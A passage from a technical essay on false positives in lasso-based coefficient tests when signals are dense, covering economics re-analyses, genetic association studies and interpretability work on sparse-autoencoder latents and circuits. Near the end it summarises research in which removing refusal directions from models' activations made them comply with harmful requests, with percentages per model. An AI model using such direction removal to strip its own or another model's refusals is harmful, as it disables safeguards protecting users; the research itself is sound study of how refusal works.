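A larger sample lowers the strength at which this happens but does not remove the problem. Wüthrich and Zhu repeated the simulation with 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, of which the same five were relevant. The lassos find all five at a strength of 0.15 but none at 0.05. The slope at 0.05 is again about 0.012, but the standard error is only 0.01, so a 5% test gives a false positive about 23% of the time. The model looks sparse by the usual standard, since only five controls matter and √n / log p is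 about 12.

### When both lassos miss every relevant control

Wüthrich and Zhu call this *double under-selection*. As noted earlier, it is likely when every relevant control has a strength of at most half the penalty in both equations. The argument is short if the controls have variance 1 and the relevant ones are uncorrelated with one another. Suppose that a control has a positive coefficient θ and that the lasso gives it a positive estimate θ̂. At the lasso's solution, the control's average product with the residuals must equal the penalty λ:

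(θ − θ̂) + noise = λ

In standard theory, λ is at least twice the largest likely noise term. The noise is then at most λ/2, so θ − θ̂ must be at least λ/2. Since θ̂ is positive, θ must be larger than λ/2. A control with θ at or below λ/2 therefore cannot enter with the right sign, and a similar argument rules out the wrong sign.

With 10,000 observations and 4,000 controls, half the penalty is about 0.05. Wüthrich and Zhu prove that controls up to this strength all stay out of the regression with a probability of at least 97%. They also prove that five controls at the limit produce a bias of at least 0.52 standard deviations, which would give a 5% test a false-positive rate of about 8%. The direct calculation above gives a bias more than twice this minimum.

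Standardising the controls does not help, because it changes a feature's coefficient and standard deviation in opposite directions and leaves their product, the feature's strength, the same. A binary feature that is active on 1% of prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even a coefficient of 0.5 gives it a strength of only 0.05. A feature with a large effect on a few prompts can therefore be as hard for the lasso to detect as one with a tiny effect everywhere.

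Wüthrich and Zhu's simulations do not include hundreds of weak features, but the bias depends on the sum of the products of each control's coefficients in the two equations. Five controls with coefficients of 0.05 in both equations give a sum of 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, and 500 controls with coefficients of 0.005 give the same sum. The bias is harder to reduce with more data in the dense case, because the lassos would need roughly 100 times as many observations to detect the individual controls. The bias reaches this size only if the products mostly have the same sign, as they do for Wüthrich and Zhu's five controls.

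### The penalty and the comparison with ordinary regression

With the penalty that Belloni and colleagues recommend, Wüthrich and Zhu find biases of up to two standard deviations at 200 observations and about one at 1,000. If the estimate is roughly normal and its standard error is correct, these biases translate into error rates as follows:

| Bias, in standard deviations | Coverage of a 90% interval | Size of a 5% test |
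|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 | 74% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 1% | 98% |

The simulated intervals show the same problem, with coverage substantially below 90% even at 1,000 observations.

Raising the penalty by half produces biases of more than four standard deviations at 200 observations. Halving it makes the bias small when the tested coefficient is zero, but not when it is 1, so Wüthrich and Zhu conclude that no simple rule exists for choosing the penalty. *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) also finds that the bias of double selection depends on the penalty. In its simplest design, with independent controls, the penalty that minimises cross-validated error selects almost all the relevant controls and leaves almost no bias, but also selects many irrelevant ones.

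The debiased lasso did worse than double selection in Wüthrich and Zhu's main design. With cross-validated penalties, it was biased, and its confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely at every strength of the controls they tried. Coverage tended to worsen as the controls grew stronger, because the bias shrank more slowly than the standard deviation. Wüthrich and Zhu attribute part of the poor performance to the high correlation between the tested variable and the relevant controls, and report better results when correlations fade with distance.

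Ordinary least squares on all 200 controls was unbiased at both 500 and 1,000 observations. With standard errors designed for many controls, its confidence intervals had close to nominal coverage however strong the controls were. But in theory, its standard error is about 29% larger at 500 observations, and 12% larger at 1,000, than that of a regression on only the five relevant controls.

Wüthrich and Zhu suggest that researchers who still want to use double selection raise both penalties by 50% and check whether the estimate changes. A large change is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but a stable estimate is weak reassurance when signals are dense, because if both lassos select nothing at the recommended penalty, they will also select nothing at a higher one, and the estimate will be identical. The earlier example with a = b = 0.3 would pass this check in almost every dataset, despite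 a false-positive rate of about 75%.

### Subsamples of real datasets

Simulated coefficients may be unrealistically unfavourable, so Wüthrich and Zhu also drew small random samples from two large datasets and compared the average estimate with the estimate from the full data. They used one dataset, covering 9,915 American households, to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan affects wealth. With 167 controls, including all two-way interactions, double selection on the full data gives an effect of $6,624, and ordinary regression gives $6,752. Without controls the estimate is $35,670, so omitting them can cause a large bias.

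Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise and report the average difference from the full-data estimate:

| Method, 167 controls | 400 households | 1,600 households |
|---|---|---|
| Double selection, half the recommended penalty | +$2,484 | +$1,198 |
| Double selection, recommended penalty | +$3,501 | +$1,872 |
| Double selection, 1.5 times the penalty | +$8,982 | +$3,095 |
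| Ordinary regression | −$475 | −$91 |

These biases are large relative to an effect of about $6,600, but wealth varies so much between households that they would add few false positives. Scaling the full-data standard error to a sample of 400 households gives about $10,300. The bias at the recommended penalty is about a third of that, so a 5% test of whether the effect equals its full-data value would reject about 6% of the time. With 1.5 times the penalty, the test would reject about 14% of the time.

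Ahrens and colleagues also tested a different set of 272 controls, based on a flexible curve in income. At 400 households, double selection with these controls had a bias of −$1,114, close to the −$910 for ordinary regression. They argue that the poor results in small samples come partly from the choice of controls and not only from the lasso.

The other dataset has test scores for 30,002 seven-year-old children and 78 controls for family background and early environment. Wüthrich and Zhu estimated the gap in average scores between Black and white children after adjusting for these controls. In samples of 400 to 1,600 children, double selection was approximately unbiased with half the recommended penalty. With 1.5 times the penalty, the bias at 1,600 children was still about one standard deviation of the estimator, which would give a 5% test a false-positive rate of about 17%.

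### Newer simulations, binary outcomes and rare features

Later simulations confirm that bias can cause false positives even when the standard error is estimated from the data. In Chetverikov and colleagues' design with 1,000 observations and 500 controls, the double lasso's test statistic averages 1.53 when it should average zero. That shift alone would make a 5% test reject about 33% of the time. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) studies estimators that combine a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment. In some of its designs, the lasso-based versions leave more confounding bias than the conventional version. The lasso-based version that leaves the least bias refits both models on every control selected by either lasso.

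All of these outcomes are continuous, but a researcher may record only whether a model refused. The variance of a binary outcome like this depends only on its mean, so if the model refuses half the prompts, the variance is 0.25 however many latents contribute. When a logistic lasso selects no latents, it predicts the overall refusal rate for every prompt. The standard error based on that prediction is correct for a null latent that is independent of the others. Understated noise should therefore cause few false positives in this case, though omitted-variable bias would remain.

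The available simulations fit this reasoning. In a design with weak signals, *Repro Samples Method for High-dimensional Logistic Model* (2024) finds that the debiased lasso's intervals always contain zero when the true coefficient is zero, so the tests produce no false positives. The intervals are too short for weak nonzero coefficients. *Accurate Inference for Penalized Logistic Regression* (2024) tests a true coefficient of 0.25 with 400 observations and up to 1,600 features, and finds that the debiased lasso's size is further from the nominal level than its own method's.

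SAE latents are also zero on most prompts, unlike the normally distributed features in most of these experiments. Zhu and Bradic's heavy-tailed features, which occasionally take very large values, are a partial substitute for SAE latents. With normal noise and only four non-zero coefficients, the debiased test rejected 14% and 17% of the time in two sets of 100 datasets, while CorrT rejected 4% and 7%. Unusual feature distributions can therefore inflate the false-positive rate even when the signal is sparse.

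Wüthrich and Zhu ran one set of simulations with binary controls, and double selection again had more bias and worse coverage than ordinary regression. They report no results for controls active on less than about 4% of observations, because computing the standard errors caused numerical problems for rarer controls. Many SAE latents are active far less often than that.

The simulations also used fewer features. Zhu and Bradic used 500 and Wüthrich and Zhu at most 4,000, while Enkhbayar's autoencoder had 32,768 latents. Theory suggests that the lasso would miss even more of a dense signal at that scale. Going from 2,000 to 32,768 latents raises the standard penalty by only 17%, but if the same total signal spreads evenly over all of them, each coefficient shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

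## Evidence from real data in economics and genetics

Nobody knows the true coefficients in a real dataset, so economists and geneticists have looked for indirect signs of false positives instead of counting them. In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) re-estimated three economic studies that select controls and then test one coefficient. All three have more observations than controls, so the results can be compared with ordinary regression. This is usual in economics. Kolesár and colleagues could determine the number of controls in 35 highly cited papers that use such methods, and only one had more controls than observations.

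### Recoding the controls changes the estimate

A regression that controls for US state must leave one state out as the reference. The choice of reference changes the meaning of every state's coefficient, but in ordinary regression it does not change the predictions or the estimate for the tested variable. With a procedure that keeps some controls and drops others, the choice may change both.

Ferrara's 2022 study of the American South asks whether more Black workers moved into semi-skilled jobs after the Second World War in counties that had lost more semi-skilled white soldiers. It has 4,903 observations and 2,252 controls. Ferrara regressed the outcome and the casualty rate on all the controls, kept every control with a t-statistic above 2.575 in absolute value in either regression, and tested the casualty rate alongside those controls alone. This is double selection with t-tests in place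 of lassos. Kolesár and colleagues repeated the analysis with different reference states, reference years and choices of which redundant controls to drop:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, any coding | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.9 |
| Selected controls, lowest estimate | 0.242 | 0.126 | 1.9 |
| Selected controls, original coding | 0.548 | 0.167 | 3.3 |
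| Selected controls, highest estimate | 0.657 | 0.153 | 4.3 |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by about 2.5 times the original standard error. A 5% test rejects under the original coding but not under the one that gives 0.242. The original coding also has a larger standard error than ordinary regression, even though selection is supposed to make the estimate more precise. This may be because the dropped controls explain part of the outcome, which becomes noise in the smaller regression.

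The abortion and crime example that Belloni and colleagues used to illustrate double selection has the same problem. Nine of its 303 controls are redundant, and a researcher can remove the redundancy in about three trillion ways. For property crime, the choice moves the estimate from 3.0 to 1.1 standard errors below zero. For violent crime, centring the variables at a different point before taking powers and interactions can reverse the estimate's sign. The estimates in the third study, Enke's work on moral values and voting, are more stable. Changing the reference categories moves them by only a third to a half of a standard error.

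In theory, if sparsity held under two codings, the two estimates would have the same leading noise term and differ by much less than a standard error. Gaps of two standard errors therefore suggest that sparsity fails under at least some of the codings, or that the samples are too small for the theory to apply. Readers usually cannot tell which coding a study used, because 76% of the surveyed papers do not describe their controls fully enough.

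### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Suppose a researcher controls for age with one indicator for each year from 20 to 79, and the outcome is one unit higher for everyone aged 50 or over. Whichever age is the reference, 30 of the other 59 indicators have non-zero coefficients. If the researcher instead uses indicators for "at least 21", "at least 22" and so on, only the one for "at least 50" has a non-zero coefficient. The two sets of indicators contain the same information and give the same predictions, so whether the signal is dense or sparse depends on how the researcher codes age.

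A researcher can replace the controls W with AW, where A is any invertible matrix. The coefficients then change from γ to (Aᵀ)⁻¹γ, so the product of controls and coefficients stays the same. If A is a random rotation of 2,000 controls, a single coefficient of 1 turns into 2,000 coefficients with a typical size of 1/√2,000, or 0.022. The coefficients in Zhu and Bradic's dense example with a = 1 are also this size, although the rotated coefficients have random signs.

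Kolesár and colleagues calculate that a random rotation of the controls gives a signal sparse enough for the usual tests with probability roughly p^(−p/4), where p is the number of controls. For 50 controls, that is below one in 10²¹. The calculation exaggerates the practical danger, because researchers don't rotate their controls at random. For example, if only a few categories differ from the rest, almost any reference category gives a sparse model. But the calculation does show that researchers who assume sparsity need to justify it for the particular coding they use.

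Gelman quotes Tibshirani, who introduced the lasso, as saying that methods like it assume the truth is sparse "in some basis", meaning in some set of coordinates. This condition is too weak to justify a test because a researcher who has seen the results can always construct coordinates in which the model is sparse, as Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) point out in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*. Asking whether a model is sparse is therefore only meaningful if the researcher chose the coordinates in advance. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are also a set of coordinates, and a behaviour that depends on a few latents of one autoencoder could depend on many latents of another.

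### Two tests of the sparsity assumption

Kolesár and colleagues propose two ways to test sparsity when observations outnumber controls. The first is a Hausman test, which compares two estimates of the same coefficient:

1. Estimate β by ordinary regression and by a sparsity-based method such as double selection.
2. For each observation, calculate how much weight its noise receives in each estimate, and take the difference Z between the two weights.
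3. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the estimates as √(Σ Zᵢ²ûᵢ²), where ûᵢ is the residual from the lasso for the outcome.
4. Reject sparsity at the 5% level if the gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors.

If sparsity holds, the ordinary regression and sparsity-based estimates differ only because ordinary regression also estimates coefficients on irrelevant controls, which adds noise. With constant noise variance, the squared standard error of the gap between them is the difference between their squared standard errors. When controls number 20% of observations, the gap's standard error is half the sparsity-based estimate's standard error, so a gap as large as the latter is enough to reject sparsity. Economists often report both estimates as a robustness check on ordinary regression, but Kolesár and colleagues argue that a large gap is instead evidence against sparsity.

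The second test compares residuals:

1. Fit a lasso, refit the selected controls by least squares, and add up the squared residuals êᵢ².
2. Do the same for ordinary regression on all the controls, and subtract its total from the lasso's.
3. Subtract Σ êᵢ²Pᵢᵢ, where Pᵢᵢ is the leverage of observation i. This is the reduction to expect if the extra controls fit only noise.
4. Divide by √(2 Σ êᵢ²êⱼ²Pᵢⱼ²), summed over all pairs of different observations, and reject sparsity if the result exceeds 1.645.

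A researcher can apply the residual test to the equation for either the outcome or the tested variable. Kolesár and colleagues checked all the tests using the studies' real controls, but simulated the outcomes and tested variables so that they did not depend on those controls. The rejection rates never exceeded 5% by more than one percentage point.

They note that the tests' power is hard to analyse in general, but it is easy to calculate when the lassos select nothing. With 4,000 prompts in the earlier example (a = b = 0.3 and 2,000 other latents), the residual test for refusal would detect the dense signal about 98% of the time, and the Hausman test would reject almost always. If latent j were unrelated to the other latents (b = 0), the residual test would do equally well, but the Hausman test would reject only about 5% of the time. This is because the Hausman test responds to bias in the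 tested coefficient, while the residual test also responds to density that causes no bias.

These are the p-values, in per cent, for the original codings:

| Outcome | Hausman | Residual, outcome | Residual, tested variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Property crime | 82.6 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| Murder | 21.0 | 43.3 | 0.4 |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
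| Trump vote compared with past Republican vote | 6.1 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Trump vote, 2016 election | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Trump vote, 2016 primaries | 15.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

For six of the seven outcomes, at least one of the three tests rejects sparsity at the 5% level. If sparsity held for all seven, we would expect this for about one outcome at most, and the smallest p-values are far below 5%. Kolesár and colleagues also tried many other codings, and for five outcomes at least one test rejected sparsity under every coding.

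This is strong evidence against sparsity but weaker evidence of false positives. The Hausman test rejects only for Ferrara's study. For the 2016 election, both residual tests reject, yet double selection and ordinary regression give nearly the same estimate (−12.3 and −12.4). The omitted controls' contributions may largely cancel, as they do in the dense example when the signs are random. For violent crime, agreement between the estimates means little, because the standard error from ordinary regression is 0.755, nearly seven times that from double selection.

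### Do economic data favour sparse models?

Giannone and colleagues estimate the degree of sparsity instead of testing for sparsity. In their Bayesian model, each coefficient is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with variance σ²γ². The model can therefore describe a few strong predictors (low q, high γ²) or many weak ones (high q, low γ²). The analysis starts with every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely and updates those probabilities from the data.

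Giannone and colleagues applied this method to six datasets covering US economic activity, growth across countries, the return on US shares over safe assets, differences in returns between shares, crime, and court rulings on government seizures of property. The estimates of q concentrated near zero only for the crime data. For the other five, models with more than a handful of predictors were more likely. The data gave fairly good information about the number of predictors but much less about which ones to include.

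The crime data come from the example that Belloni and colleagues used, for which Kolesár and colleagues reject sparsity. This rejection is compatible with the results of Giannone and colleagues, who study the equation for crime. The residual test does not reject sparsity in that equation for any of the three types of crime. Its rejections come from the equation for the abortion rate, which double selection also requires to be sparse.

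Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, object that the model cannot distinguish a zero coefficient from a tiny one. In the data on US share returns, it included two predictors 46% and 44% of the time, although their estimated coefficients were centred almost exactly on zero. Fava and Lopes also added two columns of random numbers to five of the datasets. The model almost always excluded these columns from the crime data, but included them 12% to 21% of the time in the data on US economic activity and court rulings, and more often still in the remaining two datasets. The model selected fewer predictors under a prior that allowed for occasional large coefficients.

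These results weaken the claim that most predictors matter, but they are less relevant to the false-positive rate. Weak controls bias a test through their combined contribution, and a lasso misses them whether the analyst describes their coefficients as tiny or zero.

A short list of selected features is poor evidence that a signal is sparse, because a dense signal can also produce one. Giannone and colleagues simulated 200 observations of 100 predictors, all with non-zero coefficients, and the lasso selected far too few. When the predictors together explained only 5% of the outcome's variance, even their own method tended to estimate a q (the probability that a predictor is included) near zero.

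### Thousands of tiny effects in genetics

The clearest real examples of dense signals come from genetics. A genome-wide association study measures a trait in thousands of people and tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, usually one at a time. Each test produces a χ² statistic, the squared ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error, which averages 1 when the variant has no association with the trait. In large studies, the average across the genome is often well above 1.

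Ancestry can cause this inflation. If northern Europeans are taller for environmental reasons, every variant that is more common in the north will be associated with height. But thousands of real effects can cause it too, because nearby variants tend to be inherited together. A variant that has no effect itself will still be associated with the trait if it is correlated with neighbours that do.

The test for each variant leaves out its neighbours, so it uses an extreme submodel null, which is that the variant has no association with the trait after any adjustment for ancestry. This null is normally false for a variant with influential neighbours, and rejecting it is then correct. The same rejection would be a false positive under the full-model null.

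Linkage disequilibrium (LD) score regression separates the two sources of inflation. LD is the correlation between variants, and a variant's LD score ℓ is the sum of its squared correlations with itself and the variants around it. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* describes variants with high scores as having a high degree of "friendliness".

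Suppose each of M variants has a small random effect with mean zero and variance h²/M, where h² is the share of the trait's variance due to all of them. The slope for variant j on its own is the sum of its neighbours' effects, each multiplied by that neighbour's correlation with j. Its variance is therefore h²ℓⱼ/M. With N people, the expected statistic is

E(χ²ⱼ) = 1 + N h² ℓⱼ / M + N a

where a measures confounding from ancestry or from relatives in the sample. Real effects raise the statistic in proportion to the LD score, while confounding should raise it by the same amount for every variant. A researcher regresses the χ² statistics on the LD scores and reads the confounding from the intercept, which is 1 if there is none.

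With 50,000 people, a million variants, h² = 0.2 and no confounding, a variant with an LD score of 20 has an expected statistic of 1.2, and one with a score of 200 has an expected statistic of 3. If the effects are normally distributed, a 5% test rejects about 7% of the time at the lower score and 26% at the higher one. This inflation grows with the sample size because the associations are real. A test of one variant normally estimates its noise from nearly all of the trait's variance, so the inflation doesn't come from understated noise, as it does in Zhu and Bradic's example.

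Geneticists checked the method on real genotypes from about 22,000 Europeans. They simulated a trait that depended only on variants in the first half of each chromosome and on an environmental difference between north and south. Any inflation in the second halves therefore came from confounding, and in every run the intercept approximately matched the average statistic there. These are results for real traits:

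| Trait | Average χ² | Intercept | Share of the excess due to confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 1.613 | 1.070 | 11% |
| Height | 1.802 | 1.149 | 19% |
| Years of education | 1.220 | 1.041 | 19% |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 1.247 | 1.095 | 38% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 1.063 | 0.980 | none |

Many small effects thus account for most of the inflation. Genomic control, an older correction, divides every statistic by a common factor on the assumption that all of the inflation comes from confounding. For schizophrenia that factor is 1.48, which raises the effective cut-off of a 5% test from 1.96 to 2.39. Dividing by the LD score intercept instead would raise it only to 2.03.

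The method assumes that confounding is unrelated to LD scores. Natural selection can link the two, because it affects both how much populations differ at a variant and how strongly neighbouring variants correlate. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* re-examines this assumption along with earlier evidence that selection had increased height in Britain. The model also assumes that the signs of the variants' effects are random.

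### Breast-cancer data with no known answer

Zhu and Bradic compared CorrT with the debiased lasso and a score test on gene activity in tumours from 114 breast-cancer patients. They tested whether the activity of BRCA1, a DNA-repair gene, was related to the activity of particular other genes, holding the rest of about 20,000 genes fixed. A lasso predicting BRCA1 activity selected no genes.

Four of the twelve reported genes were significant in all three tests. For the other eight, the debiased statistics ranged from 1.97 to 2.48 in absolute value, just above the cut-off, while CorrT's ranged from 0.13 to 1.60. Seven of the eight were also significant in the score test. Previous research had linked these genes to other cancers or, in one case, to ataxia, a movement disorder. Zhu and Bradic take this as a sign that the model is not sparse and that the older tests may have produced false positives.

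Their explanation is possible, but the data cannot confirm it. Knowing that a gene plays a role in lung cancer does not tell us whether its coefficient for BRCA1 in breast tumours is zero. CorrT could also have missed real effects, since it treats a dense signal as noise and was applied to only 114 patients. The lasso selected no genes, but this is weak evidence that the signal is dense. With this many genes and so few patients, the standard penalty would exclude any gene whose correlation with BRCA1 was below about 0.42, so the lasso would also select nothing if there were only a few moderate effects, or none.

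Multiple testing could also produce borderline results like these eight. A valid 5% test of 20,000 true nulls would give about 750 statistics between 1.96 and 2.48 in absolute value, so the eight do not show that the debiased test is faulty. If the twelve genes came from a search of the whole genome, a Bonferroni correction would require a statistic of about 4.71. CorrT's largest is 4.69, while the debiased and score tests both give about 5.0 for NARS2. NARS2 would therefore be significant under the two older tests, but no gene would be under CorrT, and the data could not show which result was right.

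### What real data can establish

Disagreement between two methods can show that an assumption is false, whether both methods need it or only one does. The disagreement shows which estimate is better only if one method is valid without that assumption. In Ferrara's study, ordinary regression is valid without it, provided that the linear model is correct. No such benchmark exists for the dataset with 114 patients and 20,000 genes.

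Omitted-variable bias is a property of the population, so it recurs in every sample. Repeating a study on new data therefore does not rule it out. Accurate prediction does not rule it out either, since a proxy for many omitted features can predict well.

Researchers can measure a false-positive rate on real features if they simulate the outcome, as the geneticists did with the second halves of chromosomes. For a language model, they could keep the recorded latents, generate refusal scores from chosen coefficients, and count how often a test rejects the null hypothesis for latents whose coefficient is zero. This preserves the real correlations between latents and their long runs of zeros, which the simulations with normally distributed features lack. Researchers still have to choose the coefficients, and the signs of those coefficients can affect the result as much as their number.

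## Whether model behaviours depend on many weak features

Anyone who simulates refusal scores has to decide how many latents get a non-zero coefficient. Research on language models offers some guidance, but researchers use "sparse" for three different properties:

- Activations are sparse if few latents are active on any one prompt.
- A concept has a sparse readout if a probe can predict it from few latents.
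- A behaviour has sparse causes if few latents account for it across all prompts.

As noted at the start, training an SAE encourages only sparse activations, whereas the coefficient tests need something close to sparse causes.

A signal can be dense even when activations are sparse. Suppose 400 latents each raise the refusal score by 0.32 when active, and each is active on a random 2.5% of prompts. On average, only ten are active on a given prompt. Across prompts, each latent's on-off activity has a standard deviation of 0.156, so its strength is 0.32 × 0.156 = 0.05. This is the same signal as in the earlier refusal example, where the lasso found about 17 of the 400.

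### Good prediction from a few features

Sparse probes predict a concept from a small number of neurons or latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses a typical method, which ranks latents by how much their average activity differs between prompts with and without a concept, then trains a probe on the top few. The method is based on the hypothesis that a small number of latents encode the concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits probes with 1, 20 and 100 latents on four text-classification tasks. Since the researchers fix these numbers in advance, high accuracy with 20 latents would show that 20 are enough for prediction, but not how many latents have non-zero coefficients.

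In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searches an image generator's latents for the smallest set, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all the latents. To check whether an edit has removed the concept, Baker uses a separate probe on the raw activations, because it can detect the concept through latents outside the chosen set.

A small set of features can predict a behaviour well because features are correlated. Suppose 400 normally distributed latents all respond to how dangerous a request is, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and the refusal score is their sum, with no noise. A probe on any ten of them explains 91% of the variance in refusal, even though the other 390 have the same coefficients. Ten other latents that respond to danger in the same way but have coefficients of zero would also explain 91%. If the researcher labels scores above the average as refusals,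 37 of the 400 latents are enough for 95% accuracy, so Baker's search would stop there.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), an early study of sparse probing, warned that the method may leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset.

### How many units a circuit needs

Circuit studies give better evidence about causes because they intervene on the model. A circuit is a set of internal units that researchers leave intact while replacing the activity of all the others, usually with its average. They then measure how much of the behaviour survives:

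faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of some measure of the behaviour, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced. A circuit with faithfulness 1 reproduces the behaviour on average.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) studied whether Pythia-70M chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". It found much smaller circuits with SAE latents than with neurons, which supported a common belief that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) overturned that result on the same task with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

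| Model | Units | Number in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE latents and error terms | under 100 | above 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Neurons | about 1,500 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons inside MLP blocks | about 200 | close to 1 |

Each layer's MLP block expands the activations, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and compresses the result. Earlier work had counted the compressed outputs as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead counted the neurons inside the block, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They then used a more accurate attribution method, which closed the remaining size gap with circuits of SAE latents. The resulting circuit contains roughly one in 2,300 of the model's approximately 459,000 MLP neurons.

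These counts understate the number of weak contributors. Marks and colleagues also built a circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "the athlete that the managers like does", and kept only units with an estimated effect above 0.1. The 86 remaining units had a combined faithfulness of 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on units below the cut-off. When Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used a threshold of 0.5% of the total output score, which left 257 neurons. But 200 neurons contributing 0.25% each would fall below that threshold and together make up half the total.

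Faithfulness is also a ratio of averages, whereas a coefficient test depends on variation between prompts. A neuron that raises the score on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half may contribute nothing to either average. A regression that omits this neuron leaves its contribution in the residuals, so even a faithfulness of 1 does not rule out a dense signal among the omitted neurons.

A short list of features is even weaker evidence that a behaviour depends on only a few features when the method favours short lists. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds circuits by sparse regression, which has this bias. Five latents clearly dominate in its results on a task about whether sentences are grammatical.

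SAE latents also fail to capture part of the model's activations. In Pythia-70M, this reconstruction error accounts for 1% to 15% of the activations' variance. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream, the main channel between layers, severely disrupted the model. For the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the error ranges from 6% of the variance at the first layer to 53% at a late one. A regression on latents has no coefficient for this error, so if the behaviour depends on it, the error either adds noise or biases the coefficients of latents correlated with it.

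### Different features on different prompts

Even if few units matter on each prompt, they may not be the same ones every time. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this on six tasks. For each example, it ranks the units by attribution and takes the top 10% as that example's circuit. It then calculates how much of the circuit consists of units that appear in at least half of all the examples' circuits. The results for Gemma 2 2B are:

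| Unit | Number in the model | Share of a circuit that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234 | 91–100% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9% on average |
| SAE latents | 425,984 | 17% on average |

The average for latents combines very different results across tasks. About 41% of a circuit recurs for addition, but only 2% to 5% for science questions and true-or-false logic puzzles. In all five models tested, large components (median 89%) recur far more than neurons (median 4%).

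Some of the variation between examples may be noise in the attribution scores. Two attribution methods produced neuron circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 16%. The size of a circuit also depends on the chosen 10% cut-off, so it does not measure how many units have an effect.

An ablation experiment shows that some of the variation is real. The model had to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to". Removing the 256 latents that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which made that name at least 160,000 times less likely. The latents that determine the name therefore differ from one sentence to another.

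A regression over all 1,000 prompts gives each latent a single coefficient. The lasso can easily miss rare features, including a latent that is decisive on only five prompts. Many such latents can produce a dense signal even if the model uses only a few on each prompt.

### One direction for refusal, or several

Refusal is the best-known behaviour that seems to have a simple cause. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises how the evidence has changed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space controls refusal. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, one group found families of directions that could each control refusal, and another separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing.

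In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Besides harmful requests, these included incomplete questions and requests for things the model cannot do. For each kind, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should not simply answer. In Gemma, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions estimated from different prompts of the same kind usually had similarities above 0.95, so sampling error cannot explain the differences between kinds.

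Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. At the strength chosen for Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of benign ones. Differences between the directions are hard to see at such high refusal rates, but weaker steering also gave broadly similar trade-offs.

Removing directions separated them more clearly. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts, among those the model originally refused, that it no longer refused:

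| Direction removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81% | 70% | 87% |

A single direction can therefore switch off most refusals, but only if the researcher estimates it from varied examples. As of 2026, the 2024 finding still works as a way to control refusal, but it doesn't fully explain how models represent it.

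Steering along a direction can change a behaviour even if that direction doesn't normally mediate it. Suppose later layers trigger a refusal when w · h passes a threshold, where h is the activation vector and w is a fixed direction. Adding α times another direction r raises this score by α(w · r). If r has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w, adding r at twice the strength raises the score as much as adding w, even if r plays no special role in ordinary refusals. Joad and colleagues say they use their interventions to test whether directions are relevant, not to establish that they mediate refusal.

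The same issue arises for other behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B with seven types of training prompt. Different prompt types gave distinct steering directions for the same behaviour, but performed similarly overall.

Removing a direction is better evidence that the model uses it, but many features can write to the same direction. If 400 weak latents each push activations slightly along w, removing w stops refusal even though the signal is dense in terms of latents.

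### Latents that are active on most inputs

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of inputs, despite the training penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found latents in GPT-2 small that were active on 20% to 40% of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The densest of them often had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and the paper conjectures that failed optimisation produces these pairs.

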